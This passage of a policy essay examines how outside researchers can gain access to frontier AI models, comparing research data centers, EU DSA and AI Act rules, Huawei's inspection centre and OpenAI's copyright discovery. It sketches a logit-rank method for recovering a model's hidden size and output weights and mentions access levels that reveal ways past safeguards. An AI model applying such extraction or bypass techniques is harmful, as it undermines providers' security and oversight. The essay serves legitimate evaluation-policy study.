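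A foundation or a government could remove much of the difficulty by paying the providers' list prices. A fund of $10 million would cover about 45 projects on the scale of Epoch's, or more than 250,000 small fine-tuning runs if a provider offered them at the old price. With such funding, Fraser and colleagues could have repeated their training on both datasets. The fund could also choose projects without asking what the provider wants studied. Such subsidies are normal at research data centers. According to MRDC, the Michigan center collects fees but also receives support from two universities, and it previously had an NSF grant.

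The fund would also have to pay for safety checks, which can cost more than the research. The EMERGE test described earlier has 3,202 items. If a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave ten answers of 300 tokens to each, it would produce about 9.6 million tokens, which would cost about $115 at the current rate of $12 per million. The two models that grade the answers would add to the cost. Checking a small altered model could therefore cost several times the $17.42 that Fraser and colleagues paid to make one. CMS likewise charges $5,000 a year for three more output reviews per week.

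More funding would probably not let outside researchers keep up with the companies. By October 29, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of Epoch's 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom observe that spending more produces more solutions, so a better-funded outsider would still find fewer than a company that can use its own machines at cost. But outsiders can be useful without matching that spending. Epoch's effort was smaller, but Epoch reported its failures as well as its successes, which the companies had mostly not done.

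Researchers can't buy access that no provider sells, however much funding they have. OpenAI's November price list has rates for querying GPT-6.2 Astra but none for fine-tuning it, and the fine-tuning it still lists is closed to new customers. No fund can pay for a service like NDIF on a closed model unless the provider agrees to run it. Research data centers have the same limit, since an economist can't pay to use records without the approval of the agency that owns them.

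The four most important prices in this comparison, for a seat at a data center, a training run, an agent test and a month of hosting, all fall within the range that public science already pays. Cost is therefore a weak reason to refuse access, but it is a reason to change who funds and ranks the projects. If a provider says that fine-tuning for researchers is too expensive, but still refuses when a foundation offers to cover the full cost, then expense was not the main obstacle.

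## Two European laws: access to platform data and access to AI models

When a provider refuses access even though somebody else would pay for it, outsiders can rarely tell whether it is protecting a valuable secret or doesn't want anyone to study its product. Two European Union laws deal with such refusals. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers ask a regulator to make a large online platform share its data. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them, and a code of practice attached to it includes a promise of access for outside evaluators.

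### How a researcher requests platform data

Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask the platform for data that anyone can see, such as public posts, under Article 40(12). They must apply to a regulator under Article 40(4) for data that only the platform holds, and this procedure is much closer to applying to a research data center.

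Suppose a political scientist wants to find out whether a video platform shows teenagers more extreme clips the longer they watch. She needs viewing histories and the results of the platform's own experiments. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. She can apply to the coordinator in the country where the platform is established or the one where her university is, according to *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that the coordinator in the platform's home country decides in either case. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's coordinator.

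According to the Irish coordinator's guide, Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the political scientist must show that she needs the data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to minors, and may use them only for that purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) contains the detailed rules. She must prove that she belongs to a research organization, declare that she is independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and explain how she will keep the data secure. Article 40 also requires her to promise to publish her results free of charge.

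The political scientist has to describe data she has never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these remain superficial, according to Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The political scientist can also request data that the catalogue omits. The regulation's examples of data she can request include what individual users saw, how the platform personalizes recommendations, what advertisers pay per click, and the results of tests on new features.

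If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and the means of access. The platform may have to send the researcher a copy. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, run by the platform or a third party, where she analyzes the data without receiving them. This is in effect a research data center, except that the coordinator decides whether to grant her access, rather than the owner of the data.

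The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and Article 40(5) allows only two grounds. The first is that it has no access to the data, for example because users' messages are encrypted. The second is that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. Either way, it must propose another means of access or other data that would answer her question. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

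Under the regulation, commercial considerations such as trade secrets should not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify a different means of access. If the video platform objects that its recommendation formula is secret, the coordinator can require the political scientist to work in a secure environment instead of receiving a file. The platform can also ask for mediation, but the result does not bind the coordinator. If the platform thinks she is entitled to no data at all, it may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

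With no product to sell, the coordinator is the kind of independent referee that Harrington and Vermeulen wanted for AI models.

### Few results so far

The procedure for non-public data has been fully in effect since October 2025. By May 19, 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official had confirmed that no researcher had yet obtained access.

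In mid-September, Bruns reported that the coordinators had still not approved any applications. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. These accounts conflict, and AlgorithmWatch may only have had a pending application. Even if it did have access, very few researchers had obtained non-public data more than ten months after the procedure opened.

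Some of the delay is probably normal for a new system whose regulators are still writing guidance. But the procedure also takes time because coordinators send applications back to researchers over several rounds, and a study that compares three platforms needs three applications. Having an independent body decide removes the platform's conflict of interest, but the decision can still be slow.

Companies themselves decide on requests for public data, and X approved only 4.7% of those it received, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures on researcher access, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026). *Digital Services Act*, an article on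 the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that the Commission treats a delay of more than two months as unlawful and says that platforms cannot turn a legal right into a privilege they control.

According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), the access X offered researchers was equivalent to a service anybody could buy for $5,000 or more a month. Secrecy therefore cannot explain X's refusals. X may have been protecting that revenue, its reputation, or both.

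Researchers can also sue. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International free access to public data until June 30 to study risks before the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. The right to sue is therefore most useful to researchers who have lawyers ready.

Even after a researcher gets access, the platform has some control over what she sees. Stravato Emes summarizes studies which found that tools platforms built for researchers omitted about half of the content Instagram showed users on its Explore page. The DSA also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. If a researcher asks an AI provider for "data" about its model, the provider could say the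 term covers usage statistics but not activations or weights.

### What the AI Act promises evaluators

The AI Act regulates the models themselves. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, but not to let outsiders evaluate them.

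The promise to outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined, and companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that has signed the Code arranges for qualified outside evaluators to test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The company also commits to giving evaluators enough access, information and time. Access can include the model's internals where appropriate, and at least 20 business days should be enough for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have often had much less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,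 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The latter might be a version not trained to refuse requests. Evaluators may see each version's written reasoning where it is available. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

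These promises would help with the cost of long tests and the lack of a model version without refusals. But the company still decides who qualifies as an evaluator. It must publish its criteria, but if it rejects a university group that meets them, the Code gives the group no right to appeal to an independent body. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means.

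Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

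Article 78 requires everyone who helps apply the Act to keep information confidential. Officials and their experts must protect trade secrets and source code, and may request only information they strictly need. There are exceptions, such as for criminal proceedings and enforcing the Act itself.

The AI Act therefore gives an independent academic no right of her own to study a model. She might join the Commission's scientific panel or work as one of its appointed experts, but the Commission would choose the question and she could not freely publish what she learned. Under the DSA, the political scientist chooses her own question and has to publish her results.

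### ChatGPT under both laws

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (2026). Article 40 will then let vetted researchers request non-public data from OpenAI, a leading AI provider. The company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the rules.

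Vermeulen and Lemoine expect studies of how ChatGPT chooses its sources and how this affects news publishers. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, though many conversations with ChatGPT don't use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function, as a "related system". The Commission will be able to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

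Even a generous reading would leave gaps. A researcher could plausibly request records of which news sites ChatGPT cited before an election, with users' identities removed. But if she wanted to fine-tune the model to see whether it would start favoring one party, she would be asking OpenAI to run an experiment, which is hard to describe as sharing data. Activations are harder to classify. They are numbers the model computes, so she could call them data, but OpenAI may not store them and could object that they reveal how the model works. The two laws "do not map neatly" onto each other, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

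A research data center would work well for usage records, however, because the conversations contain users' private information and a researcher can report how often something happens without identifying anyone. None of the developers that Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed in 2024 shared information about how people used its models. In February of that year, before the detailed procedure existed, AlgorithmWatch and another group, AI Forensics, asked Microsoft for data about public use of its Copilot assistant.

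### What a provider can lose at each level

Charnock and colleagues try to clarify what "appropriate" access means by defining three levels of access. They suggest, as their own interpretation, that each level corresponds to one of the Code's standards for what is appropriate.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | What the provider can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Best practice | Some capability, through a copy trained on the answers; ways past the safeguards |
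| AL2, "grey-box" | Probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as how well the filters work | State of the art | Details of the design; weaknesses in the filters |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full activations and gradients, which show how changing each weight would change an answer | Comprehensive, such as the makeup of the training data | More innovative methods | Training methods and possibly the weights |

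Charnock and colleagues would use AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large improvements, and AL3 when a release depends on the result. The right level also depends on the evaluator's question. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That helps a little, but an evaluator who wants to check the internal results needs the reports.

The risk at AL2 is easy to underestimate because probabilities look harmless. A language model chooses among a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and before each choice it computes a score for every token. In the usual design, the last step is

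z = W · h

where h is a list of d internal numbers, W is a fixed table of weights, and z is the list of scores. The provider may keep d secret because it reveals something about the model's size. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 4,096. An evaluator sends 5,000 different prompts and puts the resulting lists of scores side by side in a table, Z, with 100,000 rows and 5,000 columns. However varied the prompts are, every column comes from only 4,096 numbers, so

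rank(Z) ≤ 4,096

The rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. With enough varied prompts, it normally stops rising at 4,096, so the evaluator learns that d is 4,096. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find d for several OpenAI models. For two small ones, they also recovered essentially all of W for less than $20.

A competitor would like to know d, but unlike the full set of weights, it gives an attacker almost no help with a cyberattack.

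In the RUSI report on outside evaluation, Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. Sending prompts gets a high rating for helping people bypass safeguards and a medium rating for theft. Reading a model's internals gets a high rating for theft and accidental exposure. Changing the internals gets the most high ratings, including for tampering with the model and weaponization. Access to information about training data gets a high rating for helping a rival reconstruct the model's capabilities.

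These ratings are expert judgments, which the report calls indicative, not measurements of how often things go wrong. They cover private evaluators and independent researchers but not regulators, so they do not apply directly to the Commission's new powers. Google supported the project, but RUSI says the views are not necessarily Google's. The matrix rates the risks of granting access but not the risk that a danger goes unfound because a provider refused access. The report discusses that risk elsewhere, but a company that consulted only the matrix would always have a reason to allow less access.

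The levels also measure depth of access, which is a poor guide to danger. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a model version without refusal training as black-box, because the evaluator only exchanges text with it. Such access reveals little about how the provider built the model, but it lets the evaluator use almost all of the model's capabilities. An evaluator who reads the activations of a fully safeguarded model may learn more trade secrets but get less dangerous help. A provider deciding on access should therefore assess the risk to itself separately from the risk to other people.

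### Who can waive protection

The economist studies payroll records that the Census Bureau holds on behalf of the firms that supplied them. The Bureau cannot waive those firms' legal protection and let her publish one firm's payroll, however important her study is.

A provider can waive its own secrecy. It can tell an evaluator how it trained a model, let her read the activations, or allow her to publish an embarrassing failure rate. It can keep its trade secrets legally protected while showing them to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, because the law protects a secret while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. After the cyber incidents of 2026, Anthropic could let its employees share confidential information with METR without asking a legislature or thousands of respondents for permission.

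In this respect, access to models should be easier to grant than access to confidential records. A provider could start a research program next week, but it could also end it the week after. The economist works under a statute and an agreement that the Bureau cannot abandon just because it dislikes her results.

A provider can waive only its own rights, so it would need other people's permission, or a law, to share some of what it holds. Users' conversations contain personal information, and training data may include copyrighted books or records that a supplier licensed for one purpose. The provider may also have agreed to keep a chip company's designs confidential. These limits don't prevent it from publishing how often its model gives dangerous medical advice.

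### The provider as the subject of the research

When a provider decides whether to allow a study, it is often deciding whether somebody may look for faults in its own product. A simple calculation shows how its interests can differ from the public's. Let p be the chance that the study finds a serious flaw and R the provider's loss if it does. Let q be the chance that access leads to theft of the weights and L the provider's loss from the theft. If G is what the provider gains from the study, for example in reputation, it will allow the study when

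G > p·R + q·L

The public cares about the benefit B of finding the flaw, and about the harm E that a theft would cause other people. Leaving aside the provider's other gains and losses, the study is worthwhile when

p·B > q·(L + E)

Suppose a study has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and finding it would cost the provider $5 million but be worth $20 million to the public. The study also carries a one in 10,000 chance of theft, which would cost the provider $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The provider expects to lose $1 million from the finding and $100,000 from theft, so it refuses if the study would bring it only $200,000 in goodwill. The public would want the study to go ahead, because the expected benefit is $4 million and the expected loss from theft, including the provider's share, is only $1.1 million.

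The provider can also grant too much access. Suppose another study would bring it $500,000 in good publicity but has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The provider agrees because the publicity is worth more than the $150,000 it expects to lose. But the expected public benefit is only $200,000, while the risk of theft still costs $1.1 million. Even if the provider's $500,000 gain counts as a public benefit, the study isn't worth it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of theft precisely, but they show why an independent body would need the power to refuse access as well as to order it.

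The conflict of interest does not make every refusal selfish, and OpenAI helped fund the emergent misalignment experiments. Public agencies can have similar motives, since a study might show that an agency's survey is unreliable, but an agency does not usually lose customers to a rival because of one paper.

### Privacy, company secrets and stolen weights

Platform data complicate this contrast because they include both users' private information and the platform's business secrets. The viewing histories in the political scientist's study belong, in a moral sense, to the teenagers who watched the videos, so the platform can't waive their privacy. It can choose to disclose its own secrets, such as the price of an advertisement. The result of an experiment on users may expose both kinds of information.

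This gives the platform a respectable reason to refuse, whatever its real motive. When the EU was drafting the detailed rules, platforms argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. According to Bruns, Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. Users have a real interest in privacy, but the company that profits from their data is a poor judge of when that interest should prevent research.

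Article 40 takes the decision away from both the platform and its users. Under the European Commission's regulation, a reasoned request legally requires the platform to share the personal data it specifies, so the platform does not need each user's consent. The researcher must separately show that privacy law permits her to use the data, and the coordinator decides how to protect the data. Who can waive a secret therefore matters most when access is voluntary. Once a law compels access, the regulator becomes responsible for protecting both the platform's trade secrets and its users' privacy.

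The case for letting a provider refuse access is strongest for the weights of a dangerous model. If a criminal stole them during a study, most of the victims could be people who never used the model. The provider's commercial secrecy happens to protect these people, but the provider can give it up whenever that suits its business. Meta chose to send the LLaMA weights to researchers, and the people this put at risk had no say. The AI Act partly recognizes the public's interest by requiring adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. But it does not generally prohibit a company from publishing the weights if the company can show that the risks are acceptable.

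A regulator could therefore treat a provider's secrets differently depending on who a leak would hurt. A leak of the value of d would hurt hardly anyone but the provider, so a confidentiality agreement should usually be enough, and the provider should not be able to use that risk to block a study. A leak of the weights could hurt other people, so the regulator should be able to demand strong security even from a provider that is happy to share them. Revealing a high failure rate would hurt the provider too, but the public benefits from knowing it, so it should not count as a secret.

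The DSA's rule on commercial objections would also be a good starting point for model weights. A provider that fears theft would have to propose a safer means of access instead of refusing. An interpretability researcher might send the provider code to run, as Shevlane suggested, or work on its premises under supervision. But Charnock and colleagues say that some tools for studying a model without exposing it are still too inefficient for very large computations, so a provider could be right to refuse some studies of the most capable models for now. A regulator with its own technical experts could check whether such a refusal is justified and review it as the tools improve, which a university researcher has no power to do.

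## Huawei's source code and OpenAI's training data: inspecting a company's own property

Research data centers mostly protect other people's secrets. Two cases in which outsiders inspected a company's own secrets are closer precedents. Since 2010, British specialists have examined source code (the human-readable version of a program) from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2024, lawyers for American newspapers and authors gained access to OpenAI's code and training data. Both companies let the inspectors in despite having good commercial reasons to refuse.

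### Why Huawei agreed

In 2005 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract for Huawei equipment. British intelligence agencies later warned that the Chinese state might exploit flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, says the government already had a legal power to demand access to source code. But officials thought using such powers would do too much damage to trade and diplomatic relations. They also expected to face a court challenge and to have to compensate BT.

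By 2010 Huawei was selling to other British operators too. The government suggested a center where specialists would check Huawei's products, and the company agreed to set one up at its own expense. The committee thought Huawei had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, since approval in Britain could help it win over other governments. That approval became more valuable in 2012, when Australia excluded Huawei from its national broadband network and a committee of the U.S. Congress published a scathing report on the company.

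The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. But it could not fully assess Huawei's equipment without its source code, which Huawei began to release only in March 2012. An AI provider could similarly announce a research program long before giving anyone useful access.

### Who paid and who supervised

Huawei owned and funded the center and employed its staff. In January 2013 it had 22 employees, all British. The parliamentary committee had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the center. When the committee learned otherwise, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead.

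The government disagreed. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, concluded that the staff needed complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers, and that employment by Huawei was the best way to get it. Huawei had also signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for outsiders. An AI provider with similar agreements could face the same difficulty.

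The review instead gave the government more control over the center. An oversight board began work in 2014, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. If the members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. GCHQ also led the hiring of senior staff, and its cybersecurity branch, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approved the list of products to examine. Every year the government paid outside auditors to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

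These controls were imperfect. In 2020 Huawei was late in delivering hardware for six of nine requests, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The oversight board decided that the delays had done no harm. It was more concerned that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products, a freedom the board considered vital.

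### What the inspectors found

The staff could read source code, build programs from it and test equipment on replicas of the operators' networks. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). Some serious flaws found in earlier evaluations remained in newer versions. The board said it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks were manageable in the long term. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

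Huawei paid the inspectors' salaries, but these findings show that they stayed independent of the company. It probably helped that the government controlled senior appointments and chose which products to inspect. But nobody can tell how much the staff missed. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee that with over a million lines of code, no one could be sure of finding everything.

The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Operators install a machine-readable version, called a binary, that the manufacturer builds from the source code. To check the match, the center had to build its own binary and compare it with Huawei's. In 2018 this was impractical on any useful scale. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. In 2020 Huawei supplied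 eight product builds that passed the test.

An outside evaluator of an AI model has the same problem, because a provider could give her a slightly different model from the one its customers use. The weights would be easier to compare than Huawei's software, because a computer can reduce them to a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. But someone would have to compute the fingerprint on the provider's machines, and would also have to compare the filters and hidden instructions that accompany the model.

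The center also had to handle dangerous results, since a list of flaws in telephone networks would help an attacker. The staff gave the details to the operators and to Huawei's engineers, who could repair the flaws. The board told the public roughly how many flaws there were and what kinds. AI evaluators could report software flaws, or ways past a model's safeguards, in the same way. This would work less well for a finding about a pathogen, because no manufacturer can repair a pathogen.

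### What the government did with the findings

Operators used the findings to manage their risks, and Huawei fixed many of the individual faults. For example, the center found critical flaws in broadband equipment in 2019, and Huawei rewrote some of the code responsible. The board still saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality in 2020.

The government had learned a great deal about Huawei's software from ten years of inspection, but the findings had less influence on its largest decision. On January 28, 2020, it set conditions for using equipment from higher-risk suppliers, which for Huawei included the center's continued work. On July 14 it announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. American sanctions prompted the ban. The United States had tightened them in May, and the NCSC feared that neither it nor the center could then give enough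 assurance about some products. The board had no input into the decisions, according to its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

The sanctions also hurt the inspectors, because they worked for a sanctioned company. Their productivity fell, and in November 2020 Huawei moved the center into a separate company that was not on the American list. Measures aimed at an AI provider could likewise affect an evaluator it employs.

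Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the culture secretary decided in 2021 to stop publishing the board's annual report. The article adds that it was unclear whether the board still produced one.

### The locked room at OpenAI

In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming they had infringed its copyright by using its articles to build AI products. American courts let each side in a lawsuit demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. By October 2024 the newspaper's lawyers were examining the code behind ChatGPT in a closed room, according to a blog post quoting Business Insider (Currier, 2024, *Why The New York Times' lawyers are inspecting OpenAI's code*).

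More is public about the inspection terms in a parallel lawsuit by authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Futurism reported that their representatives could view the training data only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a locked-down computer without internet access. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them. Most of these restrictions resemble those at a research data center. But an economist there needs the approval of the agency that owns the records, whereas OpenAI could not turn these visitors away for being its opponents in court.

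The inspected company also supplied the computers, which led to a dispute in the *Times* case in November 2024. The newspaper accused OpenAI of destroying data on one of the machines its lawyers were using. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the lawyers had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where they had wrongly stored their searches. According to OpenAI, the lawyers only had to run the searches again. A neutral host for the machines would have made the accusation less likely, whichever side was right.

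### The judge's role

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handled the disputes over evidence, and either side could object to her orders before the district judge. The hardest disputes concerned ChatGPT conversations, which the newspaper wanted to search for signs that users were getting around its paywall. On May 13, 2025, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including conversations that users had deleted. In its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order unprecedented and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

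According to OpenAI, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, lost, and complied. It removed or masked identifying details and restricted what the newspaper could copy or print. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), a law firm's guide to the orders, says the court tried to balance openness about AI systems against privacy. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected text.

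A judge can also punish a company that gives incomplete or misleading evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI was fighting sanctions that could have stopped it from relying on the 20 million conversations in its defense. It denied breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). If a university researcher finds out that a provider misled her about what its logs contain, she can report it in her paper, but she can't penalize the provider.

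The court also oversaw the inspectors' conduct. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it, then withdrew it in October after OpenAI complained to the court. A research ethics board would want roughly the same disclosure about a study's funding, but here an opponent did the checking.

But a judge in a copyright case orders access only to what is relevant to the copyright claim. The newspaper's lawyers could search the training data for its articles, but they had no grounds to ask whether the model deceives its users, even if the evidence was on the same machine.

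### When compelled disclosure is a taking

A law that made every AI provider open its models to researchers would go further than discovery in one lawsuit. In the United States, it could conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto made pesticides and had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register them for sale. Congress allowed the agency to use one company's data when it considered a later applicant's product, and to publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that this took its property. The Court agreed that trade secrets recognized by state law count as property, as ELR's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) summarizes. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could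 reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law did not mention how the agency could use or disclose the data. Without an express promise of secrecy, Monsanto had no protected expectation, so there was no taking.
- From then until the end of September 1978, Congress promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, and the government would then owe compensation.
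- After that, a new law told companies in advance how the agency would use and publish their data. Monsanto could accept those terms in return for registration or keep its data and not sell the pesticide, so there was no taking.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the first period. In her view, publishing even the oldest data would have been a taking.

The ruling suggests that Congress could require AI providers to admit vetted researchers as a condition of selling future models. Congress would have to announce the condition in advance, and it would have to be rationally related to a legitimate public interest. Confidential access should also be easier to defend than publication, because a trade secret keeps most of its value if the researcher cannot disclose it.

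However, Monsanto received a registration in exchange for its data, and no American law requires a license to release an AI model, so Congress would first have to create that requirement. The Supreme Court also narrowed the precedent in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers. It held that permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return, and it contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. An AI provider would no doubt compare itself to the raisin growers. That argument looks weak for a model that can break into computer networks, but better for a chatbot that helps people write letters.

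The middle period shows the risk of promising providers secrecy to get them to cooperate. Like a statistical agency's promises to respondents, the promise limits what the agency can do later. If it then published the secrets, it might have to pay for them, and a frontier model's training methods could be worth billions.

### Why companies said yes

Huawei allowed inspection because it wanted to sell equipment, Monsanto because it wanted to sell pesticides, and OpenAI because it faced a court order. An outside AI researcher usually can't offer a company a comparable benefit or threaten it with a comparable penalty.

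The calculation in the previous section can be extended to show how much this matters. There, a provider expected to lose p·R from an embarrassing finding and q·L from theft, and it gained G in goodwill. Now let m be the chance that refusing access costs the provider a market, and let M be what that market is worth to it. The provider will allow the study when

G + m·M > p·R + q·L

In the earlier example, the provider refused because it would gain $200,000 and expected to lose $1.1 million. Suppose that refusal now carries a 1% chance of losing a market worth $500 million. The left side rises to $5.2 million, so the provider agrees, even though the study is no safer and the flaw would be just as embarrassing. For a university researcher acting alone, m is close to zero.

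This pressure can also force through a bad study, because the formula still leaves out the harm a theft would do to other people. Whoever applies the pressure should therefore also have to consider how secure the access is.

Large customers could use their bargaining power on researchers' behalf. BT's contract with Huawei gave it extra assurance from 2005, years before the center opened. A government department or a chain of hospitals could refuse to buy an AI model unless the provider let independent evaluators study it. But customers may not bother. Using Huawei's center was voluntary, and in 2013 only three of the five British operators with Huawei equipment used it. A government can do more by controlling entry to a whole market, as the European Union does with its access rules.

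Lawsuits are a less promising route. A researcher can't sue a provider just because she wants to study its model. She could work as an expert for someone the model has harmed, but she would have to study the questions at issue in the lawsuit and keep much of what she saw confidential.

### Where these precedents fall short

The Banbury center had only 39 staff at the end of 2020, ten years after it opened. Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months, and many potential recruits dropped out because of the requirements. The NCSC aimed to have each relevant product examined at least once every two years, which would be far too slow for AI models. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months.

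Much of what the inspectors learned also stayed secret. The oversight board's rules barred members from disclosing confidential information without its owner's written consent. In the *Times* case, the news publishers filed a 76-page brief in October 2026, but the public could read only a redacted version, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Courts sometimes unseal such documents. Filings unsealed in September, more than two and a half years after the lawsuit began, showed that the head of ChatGPT had called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for those of publishers, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,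 US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

A published paper has to give other scientists enough detail to repeat the work. Redacted briefs and annual totals of flaws don't include that much detail, so nobody outside could have corrected a mistake by the inspectors the way Dubiński and colleagues corrected the emergent misalignment study.

The inspectors also had no need to alter what they were inspecting, because they wanted to know what the company had made. The staff in Banbury read Huawei's code, built it and tested the result, and the lawyers in San Francisco searched OpenAI's data. AI researchers often need to fine-tune a model or change its internals, and someone must then decide who may keep the altered copy and whether it is safe to use. Neither the oversight board nor the court had to make those decisions.
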